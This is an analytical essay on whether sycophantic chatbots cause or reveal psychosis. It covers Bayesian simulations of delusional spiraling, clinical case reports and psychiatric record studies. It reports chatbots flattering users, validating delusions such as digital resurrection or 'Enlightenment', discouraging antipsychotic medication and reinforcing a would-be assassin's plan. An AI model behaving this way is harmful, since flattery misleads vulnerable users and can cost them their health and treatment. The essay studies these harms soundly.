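*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. She faces a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations, she starts by giving each answer a 50% chance. Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe.

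Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing toward the false one. One day's news might contain a reassuring study and a report of a severe allergic reaction.
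3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of the facts. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whatever claim will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The degree of sycophancy, π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. At π = 0.3, the chatbot is sycophantic in about three rounds out of ten and impartial in the rest. It has no goal of persuading the user of either answer, and it responds only to her latest opinion.

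The first simulations use a "naive" user, who assumes every reply is impartial. Chandra and colleagues call it a delusional spiral when her confidence in the false answer grows over the conversation. They call the spiral catastrophic if her confidence reaches 99% at any point in 100 rounds, even if she later recovers. The threshold represents enough confidence to act, for example by canceling a vaccination appointment.

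### Twelve confirmations

In a short example run, the chatbot always flatters (π = 1). An alarming claim is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5) as if they are safe (2/5), so each one multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5.

The user starts at even odds that the flu shot is dangerous and happens to voice a worry about it. The chatbot mentions an allergic reaction, which raises her odds to 1.5:1, or 60%, and makes her more likely to voice the worry again. If she does, the odds rise to 2.25:1 (69%), and after a third time to about 3.4:1 (77%). If she had said in the second round that vaccines were probably fine, the chatbot would have agreed with that too, and she would have returned to 50%.

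Once she has heard 12 more alarming claims than reassuring ones, her odds that vaccines are dangerous are about 130:1, or just over 99%. None of the replies depended on whether vaccines are dangerous. Her first remark was effectively a coin toss, and she grew more confident because the chatbot agreed with her.

With an impartial chatbot, three claims in five would be reassuring, and her belief would drift toward the truth. The chance that alarming claims would ever outnumber reassuring ones by 12 is (2/3)<sup>12</sup>, or less than 0.8%.

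Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π, the probability that the chatbot flatters the user. The rate of catastrophic spirals was close to zero for the impartial chatbot (π = 0) and rose with π, reaching 50% when the chatbot always flattered. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than for the impartial chatbot. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, they also simulated a chatbot that made random claims rather than pleasing ones. It misled some users, but fewer at every value of π above zero, because random errors do not build on what the user has just said.

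In the model, the chatbot causes harm that the same user, with the same starting belief, would almost certainly have escaped had the chatbot been impartial. This kind of harm is not new, since people can also flatter one another into error. Chandra and colleagues mention King Lear, and teenage friends who make each other more anxious by endlessly going over their troubles.

### When every statement is true

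Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would prevent catastrophic spirals. Their chatbot could report only true facts but could still choose the one that suited the user better. Catastrophic spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial rate even at π = 0.1.

When the user voices her worry, the chatbot has two true facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of being reassuring. Both are reassuring 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, at least one is alarming, and a sycophantic chatbot reports it. An impartial chatbot would report an alarming fact only 40% of the time. A user who has become convinced that vaccines are dangerous can therefore keep hearing mostly alarming facts, all of them true, even though most of the available facts are reassuring.

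She misjudges how much each fact should count, because a rational listener needs to know how the speaker chose a fact as well as whether it is true. She treats an alarming fact as a random draw and multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. If she knew that the chatbot always looked for a fact that agreed with her, she would reason that it could find an alarming one 84% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 64% of the time if they were safe. She would then multiply her odds by only 1.3. A reassuring fact would count for much more, multiplying her odds of safety by 2.25, because the chatbot would report one only when it had nothing else.

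By the same arithmetic, a naive user's false conviction sustains itself if π is above about 0.17 for a chatbot that can invent claims, because alarming replies then outnumber reassuring ones. The threshold is about 0.42 for a chatbot that cannot invent claims, so truthfulness gives real but limited protection. Below these thresholds, her belief tends to drift back toward the truth, although her confidence in the false answer can still exceed 99% first by chance.

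### Warning the user

The other remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues modeled an "informed" user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and each round she updates her beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot.

Informed users do far better than naive ones. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the scale on the chart for naive users runs to 60%, while the scale for informed users stops at 1.5%. With a chatbot that can invent claims, informed users' rate of delusion was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for values of π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upward, because users can detect a chatbot that agrees nearly all the time. Their beliefs mostly stayed near 50%, so they avoided the delusion but didn't learn the truth.

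Oddly, when the two remedies were combined, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled an informed user more than one that invented claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected truths are harder to recognize as flattery, and their settings support this. At π = 1, the inventing chatbot agrees with a worried user every time, while the truthful one has to disagree with her 36% of the time and so looks more like an honest source.

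They compare this to a result from economics called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent defendants. Each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing how the investigation works.

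Still, the small rate that remains among informed users is not very alarming, because anyone who acts at 99% confidence will sometimes be wrong. If a person starts at even odds and understands how her source might behave, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. If warnings worked as well on real people as on the model's informed users, they would prevent nearly all of the harm that the model describes.

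Real people may not respond that way. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some participants who noticed the flattery became wary, while others thought it was fine or even liked it. They also cite the cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling.

### What the model takes for granted

The simulations show that, if the model's assumptions hold, a conversation can create a false conviction even when the user reasons correctly. The Decoder points out that we don't yet know how often this happens to real people. Three of the assumptions matter most.

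The model assumes that the user starts at even odds. That is realistic for someone who is undecided about vaccines, but few people are undecided about whether the universe is real. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. If the user in the model began by giving such an idea a 1% chance of being true, she would need 23 net confirmations instead of 12. She would also raise the idea only about once in 100 rounds at first, and in the other 99 a flattering chatbot would endorse her saner opinion. The model therefore explains how an undecided user becomes certain, but not how she comes to take an absurd idea seriously.

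Small steps might fill the gap, if each new idea seemed debatable by the time the user reached it. Or a user might voice a fear more often than she believes it, as anxious people do, but then the explanation would again involve vulnerability.

The model also assumes that the naive user never stops trusting the chatbot. After 100 agreeable replies in a row, she still thinks it is impartial. Healthy people can make this mistake, but assuming it weakens the claim by Chandra and colleagues that their ideal user sets an upper limit on how well people can resist. Real people are also stubborn and distracted, and someone who barely listens to a chatbot is safer than someone who gives every reply its full weight.

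The third is the value of π. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate of 50–70% from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, who tested several leading models. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite the same study's finding that in 14.7% of cases, the models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. The first estimate is far above the 0.17 at which a false conviction sustains itself, and the second is just below it. Whether π exceeds that threshold therefore depends on which kind of agreement counts as sycophancy.

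Batista and Griffiths also built a Bayesian model in which the chatbot supplies examples that fit the user's current hypothesis. They proved that each user tends to grow more confident while the average belief across many users stays the same. If 60 of 100 users favor one explanation and 40 favor another, the expected split after the conversations is still 60 to 40, but with much less doubt on both sides. A survey that measured only average opinion would miss this change. The result does not depend on users having confirmation bias. In their experiment with 557 people, agreeable feedback also raised confidence.

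Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, give the user's character a larger part. They describe a belief by H, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the false answer. For a user with no initial leaning, H changes over time as

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the conversation's feedback, which pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. The second is her skepticism, which pulls her back toward the middle, and r measures how readily she changes her mind unprompted. Near the middle, sinh H is almost equal to H, so any leaning fades if a is smaller than 2r. If a is larger, the leaning grows until the two terms balance. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, she settles at about 90% certainty in the direction she first leaned.

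The feedback strength a is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much she enjoys flattery. Echoing alone cannot trap a user who is indifferent to flattery, because her a is 0. The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't enjoy flattery either, but she is trapped because she mistakes it for evidence. If Ghosh and colleagues are right, people who dislike flattery should be largely safe, but if Chandra and colleagues are right, such people should be at risk whenever the flattery looks like information.

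In both models, the chatbot's sycophancy is fixed. Ghosh and colleagues describe another model, by Paul Gallacher, in which the sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction, and users spiral faster.

### Paranoia that travels both ways

Psychiatrists have proposed accounts that describe more about the user than a single belief. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a process called bidirectional belief amplification. The user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it. The user gives this validation extra weight, partly because people favor information that fits what they already think and partly because the chatbot sounds like a knowledgeable friend. The user's suspicion grows stronger and then shapes the chatbot's next reply.

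Alongside the first belief, the user also comes to believe that the chatbot is a companion who understands her. This second belief makes her less skeptical of its replies and may draw her away from people who would disagree. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be more dangerous for people who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and for socially anxious people, who may prefer a companion that cannot reject them. They think weaker versions of the loop could affect almost anyone, though they describe many aspects of the proposal as speculative.

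To illustrate the loop, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both parts in 300 conversations. The simulated user, whose initial level of paranoia varied, complained that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The chatbot played one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. After controlling for each speaker's own earlier ratings, the rating of the chatbot's message predicted the rating of the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's ratings predicted the chatbot's (0.450).

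On a pure vulnerability account, an increasingly paranoid user would draw more paranoid replies from the chatbot, but those replies would not affect the course of the illness. The 0.374 is therefore the important figure, but it is also the weaker evidence, because the "user" was a language model. Language models adapt to whatever text they receive, perhaps more than people do. The simulation is better evidence of how the chatbot responds to the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence in both directions in the chat logs of real people.

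### The amplification spiral

Augustin and colleagues divide the chatbot's contribution into three parts and suggest that these combine into an "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have experienced it.

In the first part, linguistic alignment, the chatbot imitates the user's wording and sentence structure. In one press report, a man panicked because he thought he had lost contact with his AI partner, and the chatbot, which usually wrote at length, switched to short, simple sentences like his. Augustin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the model adapted to the user's style mostly at the start, while users moved gradually toward the model's style.

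In hyperpersonalized generation, the chatbot extends the user's ideas with new material drawn from that person's life. For example, when a man's mother was angry that he had switched off a shared printer, his chatbot reportedly suggested that she was behaving like someone protecting a surveillance device. Simple agreement would not have produced that idea. The third part is sycophancy.

If the three mechanisms are distinct, making a chatbot less sycophantic should remove only some of the harm. A chatbot could politely doubt a conspiracy while still adopting the user's vocabulary and working out the details of the plot. If the illness instead comes from the user's own vulnerability, changing any of the three should change the conversation but not the illness. Nobody has yet shown that the three combine as proposed. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis, suspect that sycophancy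 matters most, and say that it does not explain why only a minority of users are affected.

In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) look to conspiracy theories and cults, rather than schizophrenia, for parallels to the cases of people who were previously healthy. If the parallel holds, these people should have firm false beliefs without the hallucinations or disordered thinking of schizophrenia, and the researchers report that both symptoms have been uncommon in the cases described so far. They still think that in most cases AI triggered, prolonged or formed the background to a change in belief and was not its sole cause.

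Morrin and colleagues treat a chatbot's replies as testimony and ask how heavily the user weighs them. The chatbot's memory, consistent personality and warm tone may all add weight, as may the user's state, such as being on stimulants. In the Bayesian model, this weight can be represented by the factor that multiplies the user's odds after each claim, so both the chatbot's design and the user's vulnerability would change that factor. If greater trust raised it from 1.5 to 2, the user would pass 99% after seven net confirmations instead of 12.

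### Other people, and stopping early

Chandra and colleagues left other people out of their model, but their settings allow a rough estimate of how a friend would affect the user. Suppose that after each of the chatbot's replies, the user also hears one true fact, picked at random, from a friend she trusts as much as the chatbot. The level of sycophancy at which a false conviction sustains itself then doubles, from about 0.17 to 0.33 for a chatbot that can invent claims and from about 0.42 to 0.83 for one that cannot. A friend and a truthful chatbot together protect her much better than either does alone. But the friend helps only by being impartial, and one who agrees with everything she says would make matters worse.

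Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, simulated networks of 1,000 people, each influenced by a chatbot and by their neighbors. When nobody was better informed, the network kept a false belief because people who shared it reinforced it in one another. When the researchers added a few well-connected people who learned the truth, the others came to believe it too. The model's assumptions nearly guaranteed this recovery, because the informed people ignored everyone else's opinion and their own conviction grew without limit. The result without them is more informative, because it suggests that contact with other people may not be enough to protect a group whose members all rely on similar chatbots.

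Stopping early helps in the Bayesian model because a user who starts at even odds needs at least 12 rounds to reach 99% confidence, although five agreeable replies in a row would already take her to 88%. Taking a break does not lower her confidence, so if she stops at 88%, she starts again at 88% when she returns the next day. Starting a new chat would not help either, because the modeled chatbot responds only to her latest opinion and has no memory to erase.

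In bidirectional belief amplification, by contrast, part of the escalation comes from the conversation's accumulated text. A new chat with memory switched off should therefore produce calmer replies to the same suspicion and slow the spiral, at least until the user has explained everything again.

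## Case reports, patient records and self-reported harms

Researchers running a simulation can change only the chatbot, but psychiatrists see patients for whom several things changed in the same week. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe one such patient, a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A, who first used GPT-4o after missing 36 hours of sleep while on call. She had a history of depression and anxiety and took methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models, though not with chatbots, and understood how they operate.

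Ms. A's brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more, and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure that she could communicate with her brother.

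Her delusions resolved on an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy and for long conversations about whether a man liked her. Three months later, after losing sleep again while traveling by air, she once more believed she was in contact with her brother, and also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

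### Stopping and starting again

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a side effect, they look at what happens when the patient takes the drug, stops, and takes it again. If a rash appears with a pill, clears up without it and returns with the next dose, the pill is probably responsible. The test is most convincing when nothing else changes and the symptom doesn't come and go by itself.

Ms. A's history has the right sequence, but the chatbot was not the only thing that stopped and started.

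| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, through the night | Probably little or none | GPT-5, extensive use |
| Sleep | Very little | Sedative at bedtime as needed | Little, because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Antipsychotic | No | Yes | No |

The sequence is therefore as consistent with a reaction to the stimulant or lost sleep as with a reaction to the chatbot. To separate these causes, Ms. A would have to use a chatbot while well rested and off the stimulant, then take the stimulant and lose sleep without using a chatbot. A doctor could not ethically ask this of someone who had just recovered from psychosis.

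The relapse also differed from the first episode in that Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues say this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. The support is weak, because she had already believed once that her brother was reachable, and a belief can return without the encouragement that first helped to establish it. After reading the chat logs from before her first admission, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had clearly played "a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. That judgment rests on the content of the replies, since the timing can't show whether the chatbot contributed.

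### Sleep, drugs and missed doses

In other case reports, too, the chatbot's effect is hard to separate from other possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at an emergency department with delusions of grandeur and auditory hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also gone a week without sleep, drank highly caffeinated energy drinks, had a family history of mood disorder, and probably had a viral illness. Her mania cleared within three weeks of treatment, but a depressive episode followed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. This course suggests an underlying illness that the chatbot did not cause, although it might have made the illness appear sooner.

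Sleep loss is a rival explanation in these cases, but the chatbot may also have caused it. The girl remembered staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. If a chatbot keeps someone awake and the lack of sleep sets off a manic episode, the chatbot is part of the cause even if every reply was sensible. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, similarly says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that overuse, sleepless nights and isolation can push people with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. An absorbing video game might do the same, so making the chatbot less sycophantic would not necessarily prevent this kind of harm.

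In another case, the trigger was probably a night of drug use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe his brain had been perfected. GPT-4o wrote that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care".

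Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode. The chatbot may still have interfered with treatment, because it discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. Even this is uncertain, because he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care team and family had restricted his chatbot use, and he eventually recovered without taking olanzapine.

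*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the effect on treatment is easier to trace. The patient, a 19-year-old man, already believed he was receiving coded messages through online media when he entered a program for first-episode psychosis. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had barely improved. A support worker found that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to injections, and over about three months his conviction weakened. They also had him cut back on the chatbot and join a social group, so the injections may not fully explain the improvement. Still, missed doses are a well-understood cause of worsening psychosis.

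In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis says the more common type of AI psychosis is probably a relapse in someone with an existing disorder whom a chatbot has persuaded to stop taking medication. The press rarely covers this type. Such a relapse is an amplified harm, and it can happen without the chatbot introducing or elaborating any delusion.

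### Four roles for a chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a typology that sorts such cases by the role the chatbot plays. The roles include catalyst, amplifier and two that concern the content of the delusion.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Closest of the four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who had none before | New in occurrence, if the person would otherwise have stayed well |
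| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already exist | Amplified |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | New in occurrence or amplified, depending on the case |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | New in kind as a description, but possibly revealed as an illness |

Torous's example of the object role is a person developing schizophrenia who starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. For the coauthor role, the Harvard Gazette describes a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin and helped turn his idea into a plan. Even if he would have been ill anyway, he might never have acted without the chatbot, so it could have helped create the crime while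 only revealing the illness.

A chatbot can have more than one of these roles in the same case. The catalyst and amplifier roles depend on the patient's earlier health, the coauthor role on how the conversation went, and the object role on what the patient believes. Ms. A's chatbot could plausibly be a catalyst, a coauthor and, by the time she thought it was testing her, an object. Researchers who assign the chatbot only one role per patient have to decide which of these facts matters most.

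The typology also has no role for a chatbot that is merely present. If a manic patient talks to ChatGPT all night because he is manic, and the conversations don't affect his mania, the case fits none of the four roles unless he also has delusions about the chatbot. A skeptic would most want to count cases like this.

### First episodes at Vanderbilt

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study to use the typology, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched for AI-related keywords in the clinical notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard accidental matches, which left 73 people. In 28 cases, the raters judged that chatbot use had worsened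 the psychosis. Another 17 patients had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, the raters classed 18 as amplifier cases, six as object, three as catalyst and none as coauthor. One fit no category. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. This seems at first to conflict with the 18 amplifier cases, because a first episode sounds like the start of an illness, while amplification requires something already present.

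The definitions explain most of the difference. Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as the first if the patient had never before presented to psychiatric care with psychotic symptoms. For a catalyst, they required new symptoms in a "previously healthy" person. Earlier depression or anxiety can therefore rule out a catalyst without changing whether the episode counts as the first. Of the 28 patients, 24 had received outpatient treatment before, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had. By the same arithmetic, at least five of the 17 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital.

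Torous defines a catalyst case differently in the Harvard Gazette, requiring only that the person had no history of psychotic illness. Ms. A, who had depression and anxiety, would qualify under this definition but arguably not under Vanderbilt's. More than three of the Vanderbilt patients might also have qualified, with 17 as a rough upper limit. Vanderbilt's count of three is therefore poor evidence that chatbots seldom start a psychosis.

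Psychosis also tends to develop before anyone seeks treatment. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in this early stage find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that provides answers. The 19-year-old who talked to Noah, for example, was in his first episode, but his delusions came before the heavy chatbot use, so "amplifier" fits his case well.

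However, calling a case amplified can hide a large effect. Girgis describes belief as a scale of conviction from 1% to 100%, on which only complete conviction counts as a delusion. On this view, a chatbot can raise a person's conviction in a strange idea from 20% to 30%, or from 99% to 100%, but it does not create the idea. Girgis considers the step to 100% the worst, because full psychosis can be treated but not cured. A rater who learns that the patient was already suspicious would probably call the chatbot an amplifier. But without the chatbot, the patient might have stayed suspicious for years and never become psychotic. In the terms used here, the chatbot amplified the suspicion, but the psychosis was new in occurrence.

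An existing vulnerability also doesn't mean that psychosis was inevitable. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia at about 1% in the general population and about 45% for someone whose twin has it, so more than half of those twins never develop it. Likewise, some of the 18 amplifier patients might never have developed psychosis without a chatbot, even if they were at high risk, but the notes can't show how many.

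First episodes were more common among patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis (61%) than among those who had used AI for ordinary purposes (18%) or had AI-themed delusions without documented use (29%). This fits Sheffield's explanation, but it could also reflect how doctors take histories. Doctors ask many questions about what might have triggered a first episode, whereas a relapse in long-standing schizophrenia may seem to need less explanation. The absence of coauthors could have a similar cause, because a doctor might note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about a conspiracy without recording how the story developed.

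The study could not measure how often a chatbot made no difference, because the raters put patients into the main group only if chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse. That rule excluded most harmless use, so the split between amplifiers and catalysts describes cases that clinicians or raters already considered harmful.

### Small percentages of different things

The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013% of everyone in the search. Bergson and colleagues write that this figure converges with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means very little because the figures measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure is the share of people receiving mental health care at one medical center over more than three years who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a note about harmful chatbot use. OpenAI's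 user figure covers a single week and includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with the chatbot, and its message figure is a share of messages rather than people.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. This is also about 0.07%, but, like Vanderbilt's figure, it is unrelated to OpenAI's 0.07%, and the match is accidental.

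The Danish rate is about five times Vanderbilt's, partly because the Danish researchers counted more kinds of harm. Petrova (2026) mentions records in which a chatbot had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened an eating disorder. Some other patients had used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. Many cases are probably missing, but the records would also miss harmless use, and a nurse is more likely to write about a chatbot that told a patient to stop eating than about one that helped with a shopping list. The number of entries describing possible harm rose clearly over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers do not claim to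 have shown a direct causal link.

The two studies show that doctors in two countries have seen patients who seemed to get worse while using a chatbot. Neither study has a comparison group of similar patients who did not use a chatbot.

### Accounts from users and families

Many people who are harmed never appear in psychiatric records. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts from some of them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 of these accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Only 55 mentioned that the user had seen a health professional.

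Clinicians who read the 185 accounts found descriptions of delusions in 102. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the user's beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. Across all the accounts, 39 people went to hospital and 31 lost a job, and relatives or friends reported four deaths by suicide. People who fill in such a form already believe that a chatbot did harm, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. They are better evidence of its range. Morrin and colleagues present them as an early warning signal, not as proof of cause.

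The accounts seem to contradict Vanderbilt on whether the illnesses were new. The raters suspected a first presentation of mental illness in 83 accounts and a worsening of an existing illness in only 21. This was one of the judgments they agreed on least. Two raters gave the same answer 74% of the time, but they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.35, compared with 0.74 for the plainer question of whether the user had gone to hospital.

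Among users who wrote for themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, while 9% of the accounts written by others mentioned one. Relatives might not know about a diagnosis, but the main reason for the gap is probably that their form had no question about it. The combined figure of 32% is therefore close to meaningless.

This omission may have made illnesses look newer than they were, since a rater who reads nothing about earlier problems could easily assume there were none. Suspected new illnesses outnumbered worsened ones by 53 to 7 in the accounts by relatives and others, but by only 30 to 14 in the users' own accounts. The omission may not explain the whole gap, because relatives may also have written about more serious cases, and people in the middle of a delusion may not recognize that they are ill. Still, the users' own accounts are the better guide to earlier illness,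 and they describe many cases of it.

Most of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025, following OpenAI's GPT-4o update that April. The first prominent press stories about chatbot delusions appeared in the same period, and the form opened in August. The stories may have shaped some of the accounts, as Hacking's looping effect would predict. Four of Vanderbilt's 28 cases are less likely to have been shaped this way, because doctors wrote about them before mid-2024.

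### Machines in earlier delusions

The best argument that chatbots mainly reveal psychosis is that people had delusions about technology long before computers existed. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that a gang was controlling people's minds with a machine called the air loom. In 1919 the Austrian psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who were convinced that a distant "influencing machine" controlled their thoughts and bodily sensations. Similar delusions later involved radio, then television, then the internet. According to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, patients in a recent cohort believed that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts.

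Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, conclude from this pattern that AI psychosis is "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". If they are right, people who would once have had delusions about a radio now have them about a chatbot. The Vanderbilt records partly support this. The number of patients who had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use was the same as the number whose psychosis chatbot use seemed to worsen. Some of the first group may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but at least some delusions about AI probably don't require talking to a chatbot.

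The number of users strengthens this argument. ChatGPT has had at least 900 million users a week, and Girgis's 1% risk would imply that about 9 million of them will have schizophrenia at some point in their lives. Spread over 50 years, that is roughly 180,000 new cases a year among users, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. This estimate is crude because it assumes that users resemble the general population, but it is so much larger than the number of published cases that all of them could be coincidences.

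Those who think something has changed reply that radios and televisions did not answer back. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, because it only works one way. He can't say this about a chatbot. A patient who reports that ChatGPT called him special may be quoting it correctly, and a false belief that includes a true statement is harder to challenge. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* likewise treats continuous two-way dialogue as a qualitative difference from earlier technologies.

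Ms. A also understood the technology in her delusion better than many earlier patients did. According to *Ever-present threats from information technology*, almost all reported patients with delusions about the internet knew relatively little about it, and some researchers suspected that this ignorance fed the delusions. Tausk's patients also had to imagine what their machines could do. Ms. A knew how language models work, and the chatbot supplied the idea that digital resurrection was becoming real. Her case suggests that a chatbot can fill in details of a delusion that an earlier patient would have had to invent, though a single case can't show that knowledge no longer protects people.

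The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carlbring and Andersson accept that interactivity may change the risk, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can go along with a delusion. Girgis calls AI psychosis "quantitatively new" but sees it as similar in quality to what happened when patients kept finding articles and videos online that confirmed their ideas. Neither side denies that talking to a chatbot can make a delusion worse, but they disagree about whether a stronger version of an old influence counts as new.

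History can explain why delusions are about chatbots, but not how many people have them. If chatbots have only replaced other machines as the subject of delusions, delusions about radios, satellites and phones should become rarer as those about chatbots become more common, and the total should stay the same. If chatbots are creating cases, the total should rise.

### Whether a rise would show

Torous expected a wave of patients when he began to read about AI psychosis, but it never came. He says that press reports differ greatly from what clinicians see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics, and he is comfortable calling cases in which a chatbot was the catalyst very rare. His experience is useful evidence against a large epidemic but much weaker evidence against a small increase, because a psychiatrist would not notice a few extra patients among the many who arrive with psychosis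 for other reasons.

Vanderbilt's three catalyst cases amount to less than one a year. Even if all 17 first episodes had happened only because of a chatbot, they would have added about five patients a year to a center that treated more than 200,000 people in the period. That is too few to distinguish from the effects of changes in drug use, migration or diagnosis.

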